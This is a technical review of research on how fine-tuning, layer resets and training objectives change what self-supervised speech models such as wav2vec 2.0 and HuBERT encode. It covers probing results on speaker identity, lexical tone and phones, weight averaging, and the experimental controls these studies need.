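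Both speech-recognition runs in the table used 100 hours of speech, with the same batch size and learning rate. Speaker accuracy fell by 2 points after fine-tuning on TED-LIUM, a corpus of talks, and by almost 10 after fine-tuning on LibriSpeech. But LibriSpeech training ran for up to 200,000 steps and TED-LIUM training for up to 50,000, so either the data or the longer training could explain the difference.

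There is another reason to be cautious about the 90% emotion score. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned on four of IEMOCAP's five parts and used the fifth to select the best checkpoint, so no part of the corpus was left unused for the later test.

The new networks could draw on every layer, so a lower score means that a property became harder for that type of network to extract from the layers as a whole, not just that it moved from one layer to another. The results don't show which layers lost it.

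### Mixing the old weights with the new

Lin and colleagues found a simple way to undo most of the losses. They averaged each weight before and after fine-tuning:

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ′

Here θ₀ is the pre-trained weight, θ′ is the fine-tuned one and α is 0.25. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.40 to 0.80, the averaged model would use 0.50. After fine-tuning for speech recognition on LibriSpeech, averaging raised speaker accuracy from 72.14% to 82.79%, slightly above the pre-trained model's accuracy. It also reduced the phone error rate to 3.93%, below both the pre-trained and fine-tuned models' rates. After fine-tuning for speaker identification on VoxCeleb1, averaging reduced the phone error rate from 29.08% to 6.91%, still above the pre-trained model's 5.17%. It also raised speaker accuracy to 88.80%.

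Most of the information that averaging restored could have come from the original model, so its recovery doesn't show that the fine-tuned model still contained all of it. With α at 0.25, averaging moves each weight three quarters of the way back to its original value. Lin and colleagues also examined the layers' vectors after fine-tuning on TIMIT, first rotating them to match the original model's vectors as closely as possible. The averaged model's vectors were close to a mixture of 78% of the original vectors and 22% of the fine-tuned ones, with an R² of 0.985.

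The same experiments show that the distance between two sets of weights is a poor guide to how much the representations changed. Penalising weight changes during fine-tuning kept the weights closer to the original than averaging did, but the resulting representations had a lower cosine similarity to the original ones. Rotation could explain some of that difference, since cosine similarity is sensitive to it, but the penalised model also did worse on unrelated tasks.

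About 60% of the eventual increase in phone error rate happened in the first fifth of the speaker training steps on VoxCeleb1. The rate had reached 19.75% by then, although the transformer's weights had been changing for only half of those steps.

### Tone and the language of the transcripts

Tone is useful for testing whether fine-tuning preserves the information a task needs. A Mandarin recogniser has to distinguish *mā* ("mother") from *mǎ* ("horse"), which differ only in tone, while English has no such pairs.

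Shen, Watkins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding of lexical tone in self-supervised models of spoken language*, compared wav2vec 2.0 models for English, Mandarin and Vietnamese before and after fine-tuning for speech recognition. They averaged the frames of each syllable and trained a ridge classifier to predict its tone. The probe's training and test data shared no sequences of phones, so it couldn't succeed by learning which tone usually goes with a particular syllable.

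Fine-tuning raised accuracy on Mandarin tones in the Mandarin model and on Vietnamese tones in the Vietnamese model, but lowered accuracy on both in the English model. Shen and colleagues suggest that English fine-tuning tends to remove tone information because tone contributes little to transcribing English.

de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, also found that Mandarin fine-tuning made Mandarin tones easier to decode. The improvement was largest in the last four layers, and the best layer moved from 8 to 10. English fine-tuning had a similar effect on English word stress. It had a weaker effect on accents that depend on the whole phrase, such as extra emphasis on one word. Neither English spelling nor Chinese characters mark stress or tone directly, so de la Fuente and Jurafsky attribute the gains to better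 recognition of words. When the model's language didn't match the test language, the effect of fine-tuning was unclear.

The agreement on Mandarin is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies used the same public Mandarin model and the same fine-tuned version of it. The Vietnamese result gives more independent support.

In *How Far Do SSL Speech Models Listen for Tone?*, Kim, Um and Kim (2025) tested XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 with 300 million weights, on Burmese, Thai, Lao and Vietnamese tones before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning for speech recognition in the tested language gave the highest scores, followed by speech recognition in Mandarin. Even fine-tuning for English speech recognition improved on the pre-trained model, though by less. Fine-tuning to recognize emotion or gender, or to verify speakers, made little or no difference.

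| | Shen and colleagues | de la Fuente and Jurafsky | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on English | English wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers | English wav2vec 2.0, 12 layers | XLS-R, 24 layers |
| English transcripts | 960 hours of LibriSpeech | 100 hours | Common Voice |
| Input to the probe | average over a syllable | every frame separately | middle frame of a syllable |
| Test syllables kept out of probe training | yes | no | none described |
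| Effect of English fine-tuning on tone scores | lower | unclear | higher |

The studies may disagree because they handled syllables differently. English fine-tuning may make phones easier for a probe to read, even in other languages. If some syllables usually have a particular tone, the probe could then predict the tone from the phones without using pitch. Shen and colleagues prevented this, but the other two studies apparently did not.

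The models' earlier training may also explain the difference. XLS-R's multilingual pre-training probably included tonal languages, so English fine-tuning may have built on features that an English-only model never learned. The English model in Shen and colleagues' study was also trained on 960 hours of transcribed speech, which may have specialised it more strongly. To separate these explanations, a researcher could fine-tune XLS-R and an English-only model on the same English transcripts, then test both on syllables absent from the probe's training data.

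Kim and colleagues propose that fine-tuning helps when it makes the model use the right length of audio. Using spectrograms alone, they found that windows of about 100 milliseconds gave the best tone scores for Burmese and Thai, and windows of about 180 milliseconds for Lao and Vietnamese. They then trained a probe on each layer of XLS-R and calculated how much a small change at each moment of the recording would affect the probe's score for the correct tone. After fine-tuning for speech recognition in the tested language, the span of audio that affected the score in the upper layers was close in length to the best spectrogram window. After fine-tuning for emotion, gender or speaker verification, the span was too long.

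The time spans and the tone scores changed together, but the study doesn't show that one caused the other. The label timings could also favour speech recognisers. Kim and colleagues located each syllable with a wav2vec 2.0 model trained with CTC on the same corpus, and a CTC model may concentrate information about a syllable in the frames that this kind of aligner selects.

### When a probe and a similarity measure disagree about tone

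A syllable's pitch also depends on the tone before it. Mandarin tone 3 is usually low, while tone 4 falls from high to low. After a syllable that ends high, tone 3 starts higher and sounds more like tone 4. Listeners compensate by hearing an ambiguous syllable as tone 3 more often after tones 1 and 2, which end high, and as tone 4 more often after another tone 4, which ends low.

Kirby, Krehan and Gubian (2026), in *Perceptual compensation for tonal context in self-supervised speech models*, tested whether wav2vec 2.0 also compensates for the tone of the preceding syllable. They used the Mandarin model from the two 2024 studies, before and after fine-tuning. They used real recordings to make about 13,700 series of syllables, each changing from tone 4 to tone 3 in 14 steps. The syllables either followed a syllable with tone 1, 2 or 4 or occurred alone.

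For each ambiguous syllable X, they calculated its relative similarity to the two ends of its series:

sim(X, T4) = 1 − D(X, T4) / [D(X, T4) + D(X, T3)]

D is cosine distance, and T4 and T3 are the clear examples of each tone. If X is 0.1 from T4 and 0.3 from T3, its similarity to T4 is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. If the model compensates for the preceding tone, this similarity should be lower after a tone that ends high than after one that ends low.

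The pre-trained model showed no such effect in any layer. In the later layers of the fine-tuned model, ambiguous syllables moved slightly towards tone 3 after tone 1. But the effect was much smaller than in people, and tone 2 behaved like tone 4 instead of like tone 1.

Linear probes, by contrast, showed some compensation in both versions, and their responses were most like those of listeners at layer 8 of the fine-tuned model. However, when syllables were presented alone, the probes on the fine-tuned model strongly favoured tone 4 whatever the pitch. This failure may be partly because Kirby and colleagues had trained the probes on syllables from whole sentences.

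Whether fine-tuning introduced compensation or strengthened compensation the model already had therefore depends on the measure. Cosine distance could miss an effect limited to a few directions in the vectors. A probe can find those directions, but it may rely on other cues that correlate with the tone labels. Kirby and colleagues give more weight to the similarity results and suggest that the model may need training on labelled data to learn this kind of compensation. Earlier work found that a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for English compensates for assimilation, in which one sound becomes more like its neighbour.

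### Comparisons with listeners and brain recordings

Human judgements can also provide a property score. In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) used ratings from −3 to 3 of how alike pairs of voices sound. The voices came from a Japanese corpus of 100 speakers and from 52 women in an English corpus. For each layer of 43 models, they averaged the vectors from ten recordings per speaker, calculated the similarity between every pair of speakers and correlated these similarities with the ratings.

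In deeper layers, versions of HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 fine-tuned for speech recognition matched the ratings less well than their pre-trained versions did. In a WavLM model trained further to represent speakers, the match stayed almost constant across layers. This pattern is consistent with HuBERT's loss of speaker accuracy, but the two scores measure different things. A probe could identify every speaker correctly from a layer that has almost no correlation with the ratings, for example if the layer places all the speakers at nearly equal distances from one another. Kishi and colleagues therefore show that fine-tuning for speech recognition changes how the layers arrange voices, but not necessarily that it removes information about them.

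*Representational Alignment between Deep Neural Networks and Human Brain in Speech Processing* also uses EEG from 20 people to compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The model is AV-HuBERT, a relative of HuBERT that takes sound and video. The researchers fine-tuned it to transcribe talks with street or playground noise as loud as the speaker, accompanied by video of the noisy scene. They estimated how each person's EEG responds to four features: the changing loudness of the speech, the changing loudness of the noise, the start of each word and how unpredictable each word is. From these estimates they simulated a separate brain response to each feature and used RSA to compare it with every layer.

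After fine-tuning, similarity to the noise response rose in layers 1 to 5 and fell in layers 6 to 9, and its peak moved from layer 6 to layer 4. Similarity to the two word responses rose in layers 2 to 8. Similarity to the speech-loudness response fell in almost every layer. The researchers suggest that the fine-tuned model may separate noise from speech earlier, which would reduce the effect of noise on later layers.

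The experiment can't show that learning to transcribe caused these shifts. Pre-training had used faces and speech without added noise, so fine-tuning changed the sound and the video as well as the task. The simulated responses are also filtered versions of the four features, so the similarities may reflect those features more than other activity in the brain. All the comparisons use the same 16 recordings, each about a minute long, and having many electrodes and participants doesn't make up for such a small sample of speech.

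### Controls for data, training time and rotation

Continued pre-training is a direct control for the effect of new recordings, because it changes the audio without adding transcripts or other labels. Lin and colleagues continued HuBERT's pre-training on three corpora and measured the result with a combined score for English tasks, on which filter-bank features score 0 and the best known results score 1,000. The original HuBERT scored 870. Further pre-training on Mandarin lowered this to 790 and on Spanish to 748, while English interviews left it almost unchanged at 868. Fine-tuning for speech recognition on LibriSpeech lowered it to 805, so a change of language can reduce the score as much as a change of task.

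The English result is only weak evidence that extra training is harmless on its own. The learning rate was a tenth of the one used for speech recognition, so the weights probably changed much less. A closer control would use the same recordings, learning rate and number of steps as the fine-tuning under study.

| Other possible cause of a changed score | Control |
|---|---|
| New recordings | continue pre-training on the fine-tuning audio without labels, and test on a separate corpus |
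| Longer training | save intermediate checkpoints and compare tasks after equal numbers of steps |
| Labelled training of any kind | fine-tune another copy on an unrelated task with the same recordings |
| Rotation or stretching | train a new probe for each version, and use CCA to compare the versions |
| Chance differences between training runs | repeat the fine-tuning with different random seeds |

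*Beyond Decodability* includes versions of wav2vec 2.0-Base fine-tuned for speech recognition and for speaker identification, which help separate the effect of one task from that of fine-tuning in general. Kim and colleagues' emotion, gender and speaker models help in a similar way. Those models' tone scores stayed close to the pre-trained model's, so the gain from English speech recognition can't be something any further training would produce.

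An unrelated task is a fair control only if it changes the layers by a similar amount. Telling men's voices from women's is easy, and a model might learn it with only small changes to its upper layers. Its tone scores would then stay the same whether or not the task was related to tone. Kim and colleagues don't report how much each kind of fine-tuning changed XLS-R. Comparing each fine-tuned version with the original using CCA would measure this without new labels.

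## Retraining with reset layers and frozen features

Fine-tuning for speech recognition changes the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0 most. The pre-trained weights in those layers may have been a useful starting point, or they may have hindered training and had to be overwritten. Comparing the layers before and after fine-tuning can't show which, so some researchers retrain the model with layers reset or features frozen.

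Researchers can reset chosen layers to new random weights, fine-tune the whole model, and compare its WER with that of a normally fine-tuned model. They can also freeze the pre-trained model and train a separate recogniser on the output of each layer. Both experiments need only recordings and transcripts, not phone or word timings.

### New weights for the top layers

Pasad and colleagues (2021) suspected that the top layers of wav2vec 2.0-Base are a poor starting point for speech recognition, because they contain less phone and word information than the middle layers. Zhang, Wu and colleagues had already reset the top layers of BERT, a text model, and improved its average score on every dataset they tried (*Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning*, 2020).

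With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the top three layers of wav2vec 2.0-Base cut word error rate (WER) from 49.0% to 44.1% on clean test recordings and from 56.7% to 51.8% on harder ones. With one hour, resetting only the top layer cut WER from 20.3% to 19.8% on the clean recordings and from 29.8% to 29.3% on the harder ones. With ten hours, the same reset cut it from 11.3% to 10.9% on the clean recordings and from 20.6% to 19.4% on the harder ones. Pasad and colleagues chose how many layers to reset for each amount of data by comparing WER on development recordings.

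A 2024 blog post, *A Very Brief Investigation of Using Finetuning To Interpret Wav2Vec 2.0*, repeats the experiment with ten hours of LibriSpeech, half clean and half harder. Each figure is the average of three runs with different random seeds, which determine random choices such as the new weights and the order of the training examples.

| Layers reset | Validation WER | Test WER, clean | Test WER, harder |
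|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.87% | 10.71% | 19.47% |
| 12 | 14.30% | 10.93% | 19.58% |
| 11 and 12 | 13.80% | 10.82% | 19.45% |
| 10, 11 and 12 | 15.34% | 11.49% | 21.18% |

Resetting one or two layers made almost no difference. Resetting three raised WER by 0.8 points on clean speech and 1.7 on harder speech. The post concludes that the top two pre-trained layers contain almost no information useful for speech recognition, but that layer 10 contains some.

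### The disagreement at ten hours

With ten hours of speech and only layer 12 reset, Pasad and colleagues found a drop of 0.4 points on clean speech and 1.2 on harder speech, while the post reported rises of 0.2 and 0.1. Both used the same pre-trained model. Chance or differences in the training recipe could explain the disagreement.

Neither source reports how much WER varied between seeds. *Seeds Before Objectives* (Batra, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for a similar amount of speech, 8.8 hours of Garhwali, a Himalayan language. Across five fine-tuning runs of w2v-BERT 2.0, a multilingual model with 580 million weights, WER ranged from 46.3% to 47.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points.

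The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times that of one run, or about 0.86 points. If LibriSpeech runs varied as much, a drop of 0.4 points could easily be chance, and even 1.2 would be weak evidence. However, WER was about four times as high on Garhwali as on clean LibriSpeech, and the variation may be smaller when there are fewer errors. If it shrinks in proportion to WER, the standard deviation of a difference would be about 0.2 points on clean speech and 0.4 on harder speech. The drops that Pasad and colleagues found would then be two to three standard deviations, and harder to attribute to chance.

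Researchers often put an error bar on WER by resampling the test recordings, which doesn't measure differences between training runs. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares the two kinds of variation in a speech language model. For one group of speakers, WER differed by up to 4.68 points across six seeds, while the 95% interval from resampling was 1.76 points wide.

Choosing the number of reset layers on development data may also have exaggerated the gains. Suppose three reset models are really no better than the standard one, and WER varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the three will be about 0.4 points better than average. Testing it on new recordings won't remove all of this advantage, because a run that happened to train well will tend to do well on those too.

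This kind of selection can't easily explain the 4.9-point gain with ten minutes of speech, but a single failed run could. When Batra and colleagues fine-tuned HuBERT on Garhwali, one seed gave a WER about 6 points above the average of the other four.

The post's training recipe may also have put the reset models at a disadvantage. It freezes the wav2vec 2.0 part of the system for the first three of ten epochs (passes through the training data). If that included the reset layers, as the description suggests, the new output layer spent those three epochs learning to use the output of frozen layers with random weights. The reset layers would then have had seven epochs to learn, with the learning rate falling from the sixth epoch onwards.

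The benefit of resetting layers can depend on how long the model is trained. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,000 examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 20 seeds per setting. After three epochs, accuracy was 52.2% for the standard model and 66.4% for the one with reset layers. After longer training, it was 67.5% and 68.8%, so the advantage of resetting shrank from 14.2 points to 1.3.

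A more recent speech comparison was inconclusive. In *Windowed SummaryMixing*, Menon, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) trained the last one to four attention blocks of two 24-layer models, wav2vec 2.0 Large and XLS-R, on Hindi and Spanish. The blocks started from either pre-trained or random weights, and the rest of each pre-trained model stayed frozen. Random weights gave a lower WER in eight of the 16 comparisons and a higher WER in the other eight. However, with pre-trained blocks, XLS-R's WER is exactly 4.35 points below wav2vec 2.0's in all four Hindi results and exactly 7.08 points below in all four Spanish results. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such constant gaps, so the published table may contain an error.

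### What a reset tests

Resetting a layer replaces its weights with random ones. The final WER shows whether the old weights were a better starting point, but it doesn't directly show what the layer's old vectors encoded. For instance, Huo and Dunbar's linear probes could identify most phones from the last two layers of wav2vec 2.0, so those layers contain plenty of information relevant to speech recognition, even if their weights are easy to replace.

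If resetting layers leaves WER unchanged, the old weights may have been of no use to the recogniser, fine-tuning may have restored what they did, or other layers may have compensated. Other layers can plausibly compensate because a transformer layer adds its result to its input, so information from the layer below can pass through even a layer with random weights. WER also reflects only information that helps with transcription, so resetting a layer that encodes the speaker perfectly might have no effect on it.

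In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) compared resets with probes. They kept the first k layers of BERT, reset the layers above, and fine-tuned the whole model on 500, 5,000 or 50,000 examples. They also trained linear probes for the same tasks on every layer of the frozen model. Probe accuracy was near chance in the first six layers. Yet keeping those six layers and resetting the rest gave much better results after fine-tuning than resetting everything, at least with larger datasets. The early layers therefore did useful processing for these tasks, even though a linear probe couldn't extract the answers from their vectors.

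With 500 examples, the resetting results were much closer to the probe results. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a small dataset allows few updates before the model overfits, so fine-tuning must rely on what the layers already compute. With more data, the model can learn replacements for its middle and upper layers.

If speech models behave in the same way, the experiment with ten minutes of speech is more informative. Ten hours may be enough to relearn layers 11 and 12, so the unchanged WER in the post might be weak evidence of what those layers contained before the reset. Ten minutes allows much less relearning, so resetting useful layers should have made performance worse. Pasad and colleagues instead found a large improvement, which supports their view that the top layers were a poor starting point. The main weakness is that they report a single figure with no measure of variation between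 seeds.

### Recognisers on frozen layers

Freezing the model prevents relearning inside it. *A Very Brief Investigation of Using Finetuning To Interpret Wav2Vec 2.0* trains a separate recogniser on each layer of the frozen model. Each recogniser is a three-layer bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the frames forwards and backwards. WER was lowest with layer 8 on both clean and harder speech, and high with the early layers and the final one. The post presents this as further evidence for the autoencoder-style return towards the input.

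However, a bidirectional LSTM is a very powerful probe. With 1,024 units in each direction, this one has about 65 million weights, more than two thirds as many as wav2vec 2.0-Base. A linear map from 768 numbers to the 30 output characters would have about 23,000. The LSTM can also combine information from the whole recording, so it can add context that a layer's vectors lack. A low WER therefore shows that the layer and the LSTM together transcribe speech well, but not how much each contributes.

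*Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* shows how much an LSTM can add. With about 16 hours of Basque training speech, nine frozen models had an average WER of 44.7% when the recogniser was a two-layer LSTM and 69.5% when it was a small network that processes each frame separately.

The peak in the middle layers doesn't seem to depend on the LSTM, though. Batra and colleagues trained a linear recogniser on frozen layers of the 24-layer w2v-BERT 2.0. Layer 16 gave the best result, with a WER of 85.8%, compared with 99.5% at layer 24. These recognisers were almost useless, but their scores rose and fell across the layers in the same way as the post's. After fine-tuning, layer 24 was best, at 46.6%, as expected, because fine-tuning had trained that layer to feed a linear output layer. Batra and colleagues used one seed and describe the analysis as exploratory.

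In *Can Layer-wise SSL Features Improve Zero-Shot ASR Performance for Children's Speech?* (2025), the best frozen wav2vec 2.0 layer was layer 21, with a WER of 21.52%. The model had presumably already been fine-tuned, since it could transcribe the recordings itself with a WER of 22.63%. Fine-tuning may also explain why the best layer was near the top, so this result doesn't contradict the post's result for a model that had only been pre-trained.

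The same study shows why it helps to vary the amount of training data. When the recogniser's training set grew to 100 hours of LibriSpeech, WER hardly changed with layer 21 (21.47%) but fell from 66.29% to 50.93% with MFCCs. A recogniser that starts from MFCCs has more left to learn, so it benefits more from extra data. Like description length, the size of this benefit shows how easily a recogniser can use its input.

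In the 2025 thesis, Pasad compared recognisers that used a single layer with recognisers that used a learned weighted sum of all layers. For most tasks, the best single layer did at least as well as the weighted sum, and it was never one of the final two layers. The learned weights correlated only moderately with how well each layer worked on its own (average rank correlation 0.66). The CCA similarity between a layer and word labels correlated more strongly (0.90).

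Pasad also found that recognisers on layers 22 and 24 of a large wav2vec 2.0 model failed to train at all, although both layers had a reasonable CCA score of 0.6. A high WER can therefore mean that the optimisation failed rather than that the layer lacks the information. Trying several learning rates and seeds for every layer would help distinguish the two.

### Missing controls

Neither of the wav2vec 2.0-Base studies reset an equal number of lower layers for comparison, so the top layers may be unusually easy to replace, or ten hours of speech may be enough to repair any one or two layers. The rise in WER after resetting three layers in the post could mean that layer 10 was useful, but three random layers in a row may also be harder to train than two. Resetting layer 10 alone would separate these explanations.

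Tamkin and colleagues ran such controls on BERT. They reset each block of three consecutive layers in turn, then kept only that block and reset all the other layers. The early layers were generally the most useful, but the pattern depended on the task. For matching questions with answers, almost all the benefit came from the first four layers. For judging whether film reviews were positive, resetting the middle layers was particularly harmful.

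They also shuffled the order of the pre-trained layers before fine-tuning. On average, the shuffled model did little better than one with random layers. Shuffling leaves the weights inside each layer unchanged, so this result rules out the idea that pre-training helps only by giving each layer weights of a convenient size.

Another useful control would be to remove the top layers and attach the output layer lower down. If an 11-layer model did as well as one with a reset twelfth layer, the benefit of resetting would come from removing the old layer, not from training a new one. In a related experiment, Chen and Asgari (2021), in *Interpreting A Pre-trained Model Is A Key For Model Architecture Optimization*, built a version of wav2vec 2.0 that avoids blocks whose attention patterns they judged abnormal, and trained it on 100 hours of LibriSpeech. Its WER on clean speech was about 4.8 points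 lower than the original model's, but only 0.9 points lower when a language model helped choose the words, so studies should also report how they turn the model's output into text.

Researchers could test for relearning by using CCA to compare the reset layers after fine-tuning with the same layers in a normally fine-tuned model. High similarity would suggest that fine-tuning had produced much the same representation from a random start.

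Researchers can also reset a layer after all training has finished. *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019) returns one layer of a trained network to its original random weights, or gives it new random ones, and tests the network without retraining it. *Exploring Heterogeneous Characteristics of Layers in ASR Models for More Efficient Training* (2021) applies this test to every layer of several Conformer speech recognisers. It calls a layer "ambient" if resetting it does little harm and "critical" otherwise. Because the other layers aren't retrained to compensate, the test shows how much the finished recogniser depends on the layer's trained weights, but not whether pre-training gave that layer a useful start.

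### Quick tests of a hypothesis

The post presents its experiments mainly as a quick way to falsify hypotheses, and leaves confirmation to tools such as probing. Batra and colleagues fine-tuned a model six times the size of wav2vec 2.0-Base on 8.8 hours of speech in about 1.4 hours on one graphics processor. At that speed, an experiment with four versions and three seeds for each would take less than a day.

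Resetting layers is a good way to test whether fine-tuning needs to start from their pre-trained weights. The post's results are strong evidence that a good recogniser doesn't need the pre-trained weights of layers 11 and 12, at least when it is fine-tuned on ten hours of English audiobooks.

The autoencoder-style account is harder to falsify by resetting layers because it concerns what the layers represent. If resetting layers 11 and 12 had doubled the WER, they could still have been partly reconstructing the input, since weights that do this may be easier to adapt than random ones. The result would count against the account only if one also assumed that layers specialised for pre-training are a poor starting point for speech recognition.

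The autoencoder-style account predicts the unchanged WER reported in the post, but the same result would also be expected if ten hours of speech can retrain the top two layers of any similar model. Running the experiment on HuBERT-Base, where phone information stays high in the final layers, would help separate these explanations. If resetting layers 11 and 12 did no harm to HuBERT either, the unchanged WER in wav2vec 2.0 would be little evidence for the autoencoder-style account. If HuBERT became clearly worse, relearning alone couldn't explain the wav2vec 2.0 result.

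## Comparing models by objective, architecture and stage of pre-training

HuBERT-Base and wav2vec 2.0-Base have almost the same architecture and were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, but phone information stays high in HuBERT's final layers and drops in wav2vec 2.0's. The training objective is an obvious possible explanation, since HuBERT predicts labels and wav2vec 2.0 solves a contrastive task. However, the models also differ in where their targets come from, whether the targets change during training and how many rounds of training there are, so comparing the two released models can't separate the effects of these differences.

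Most pairs of released models, such as Whisper-small and wav2vec 2.0-Base, differ in more than one way. The table ranks five comparison designs from the weakest evidence about causes to the strongest.

| Design | What stays the same | What else could explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of released models | test recordings and probes | architecture, objective, data, size, fine-tuning |
| Released models with equal size and data | also size and training data | objective, targets, training recipe |
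| New models trained on shared data | also most of the recipe | any other choice that differs, chance |
| New models that differ in one choice | everything except that choice | chance differences between runs |
| The same, with shared starting weights and data order | also the starting point | very little |

The stronger designs need new training runs, so they usually cover a few small models. A survey can include models with billions of weights, which few research groups could retrain.

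### A survey of 24 released models

*Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, from January 2026, compares 17 transformers with 7 Conformers. The researchers gave the models more than 50,000 recordings from seven corpora of native and non-native English. They trained linear probes on every layer to predict acoustic measures such as pitch and loudness, the speaker's gender and accent (labelled by first language), the phone, and the length of the recording.

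The models have between 4 and 48 layers, so their layer numbers aren't comparable. The survey therefore expresses each peak as a fraction of the model's depth:

π = number of the best layer / total number of layers

Layer 0 is the input to the first transformer or Conformer layer, and any convolutional layers below it don't count. A peak's position is its layer number divided by the number of layers, so a peak at layer 6 of 12 and one at layer 16 of 32 both have a position of 0.5. To control for size, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts this position from the architecture and the logarithm of the number of weights.

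| Property | Conformers (7) | Transformers (17) | p | p, controlling for size | Transformers except Whisper (5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic measures | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.940 | 0.729 | 0.18 |
| Gender | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.15 |
| Accent | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.004 | 0.041 | 0.34 |
| Phones | 0.21 | 0.49 | 0.010 | 0.096 | 0.31 |
| Recording length | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.071 | 0.240 | 0.48 |

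The paper concludes that Conformers identify categories such as phones earlier than transformers do, perhaps because their convolutions are good at detecting local patterns. The significance threshold, corrected for five tests, is 0.01. The result for accent meets this threshold and the result for phones just about does, but neither meets it after controlling for size.

The unequal groups are a bigger problem than size. Twelve of the 17 transformers are versions of Whisper, which share an objective and much of their training data. The other five peak for gender and accent at almost the same depth as the Conformers. The difference in these two properties is therefore between Whisper and all the other models, not between transformers and Conformers. The researchers acknowledge that Whisper's peaks come later but still treat architecture as the main influence.

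The other five transformers' phone peaks average 0.31 but range from 0.00 to 0.90. Without Phi-4-multimodal, which peaks latest, the average is 0.17, slightly earlier than the Conformers'. The survey's most closely matched pair is two large versions of wav2vec 2.0, one built from Conformer layers and one from transformer layers. Their phone peaks are at 0.06 and 0.01, although the transformer had also been fine-tuned for speech recognition.

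The phone peaks themselves are also unreliable. Probes on each model's best layer identified only 6% to 17% of phones correctly, whereas linear probes in other studies identify most of them. The paper reports no majority baseline and notes that it did not control for differences in frame rate. When accuracy is this low, small errors can change which layer scores highest.

A classifier given a model's five peak positions correctly identified its architecture in 19 of 24 cases, compared with 17 for always answering "transformer".

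The survey's comparison between multilingual and English-only versions of Whisper is much better matched. Both versions exist at four sizes, and no peak position differed significantly between them. Four pairs are enough to detect only a large effect, but the result gives no sign that multilingual data caused Whisper's late gender and accent peaks. The multitask objective and the amount of training data remain possible causes.

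### Models that share their training data

An older study, *Similarity Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Chung, Belinkov and Glass, 2020), suggests that the similarity between models depends more on their objective than on their architecture. It compared nine models trained on the same 960 hours of LibriSpeech. The models combined recurrent, transformer and convolutional designs with three objectives: predicting a future frame, reconstructing hidden frames, and picking the true future frame out of a set of distractors. Two models with the same objective were always more similar to each other than to a model with a different objective, even one with the same architecture. Most of the models had only three layers and none was a Conformer, so this result doesn't directly contradict the survey.

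Two of the nine models differed only in their distractors, which one drew from different speakers and the other from the same recording as the true frame. Chung and colleagues probed 15 checkpoints of each. In the first model, errors in recognising the speaker fell along with the training loss (correlation 0.76). In the second, the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.07), as expected if recognising the voice doesn't help to reject distractors from the same voice. Like the second model, wav2vec 2.0 takes its distractors from the same recording.

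The Base versions of HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec are the same size and were trained on the same data. Sadok and Alameda-Pineda found that phones were easiest to decode from layers 7 and 8 in HuBERT and WavLM but from layer 4 in data2vec. They also compared three versions of WavLM, in which size affected entropy and curvature more than the amount of training data did. Base-Plus is the same size as Base but was trained on about 100 times as much data, and its curves for both measures closely followed Base's. Large has twice as many layers as Base, and its curves were markedly different.

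*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) compared 11 released models. In those trained with a contrastive loss, phone and word information peaked in lower layers than in HuBERT and its relatives. Either the form of the loss or the source of the targets could explain this difference, because the models with a contrastive loss were also the ones whose targets came from the transformer's input.

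They suspected the source because of a result in the original HuBERT paper. Hsu and colleagues had clustered the vectors from every layer and measured how well the clusters matched phones. The match generally improved towards the top of the second-round model, but in the first-round model it was best around layer 6 and became much worse in the last few layers. Both rounds use the same classification loss, so the loss can't explain the difference.

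### Changing the loss and the labels separately

*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (Huo and Dunbar, 2025) tested the effects of these two factors directly by training four models on LibriSpeech for 250,000 updates each. Two used HuBERT's loss and two used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss with 100 distractors. Within each pair, one model learned from first-round labels, which are clusters of MFCCs, and the other from second-round labels, which are clusters of layer 6 outputs from the first-round HuBERT.

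The scores depended heavily on the labels and hardly at all on the loss. In both first-round models, the CCA score for words peaked at about 0.60 in layers 6 and 7, then fell almost to its initial level. In both second-round models, it peaked at about 0.66 in layer 9 and fell much less. Phone scores dropped sharply after layer 9 only in the first-round models. Speaker scores were highest in the final layers of the first-round models, but dropped clearly in those layers of the second-round models.

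Second-round models build on an earlier model, so they have had more training in total. To test whether the extra training mattered, Huo and Dunbar trained wav2vec 2.0 for 500,000 updates, as many as two rounds of HuBERT combined. Its curves still resembled those of the first-round models. Huo and Dunbar also trained a third-round HuBERT on clusters from layer 9 of the second-round model. Word scores rose again, phone scores hardly changed, and speaker scores in the final layers fell further.

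The second-round labels come from a different source than the first-round labels and use 500 clusters instead of 100. Hsu and colleagues provide a check on this by measuring how much of the uncertainty about the phone disappears once the cluster is known, and how well models perform after a short pre-training run on each set of labels and fine-tuning on ten hours of speech.

| Labels | Uncertainty about the phone removed | WER after fine-tuning |
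|---|---|---|
| 100 clusters of MFCCs | 24% | 17.9% |
| 500 clusters of MFCCs | 28% | 18.4% |
| 500 clusters of layer 6, first round | 64% | 11.9% |
| 500 clusters of layer 9, second round | 70% | 10.8% |

Increasing the number of MFCC clusters fivefold changed little, so the source of the labels is probably what matters.

In the 2021 account of wav2vec 2.0, the training task shapes the top layers, and these results extend that account to both rounds of HuBERT. A first-round model is trained to predict MFCC clusters, which describe the sound of a frame and match phones poorly, so its last layers turn more abstract information back into acoustic detail. A second-round model is trained to predict clusters from layer 6 of the first-round model, which already correspond fairly well to phones, so it can keep phone information through its last layers.

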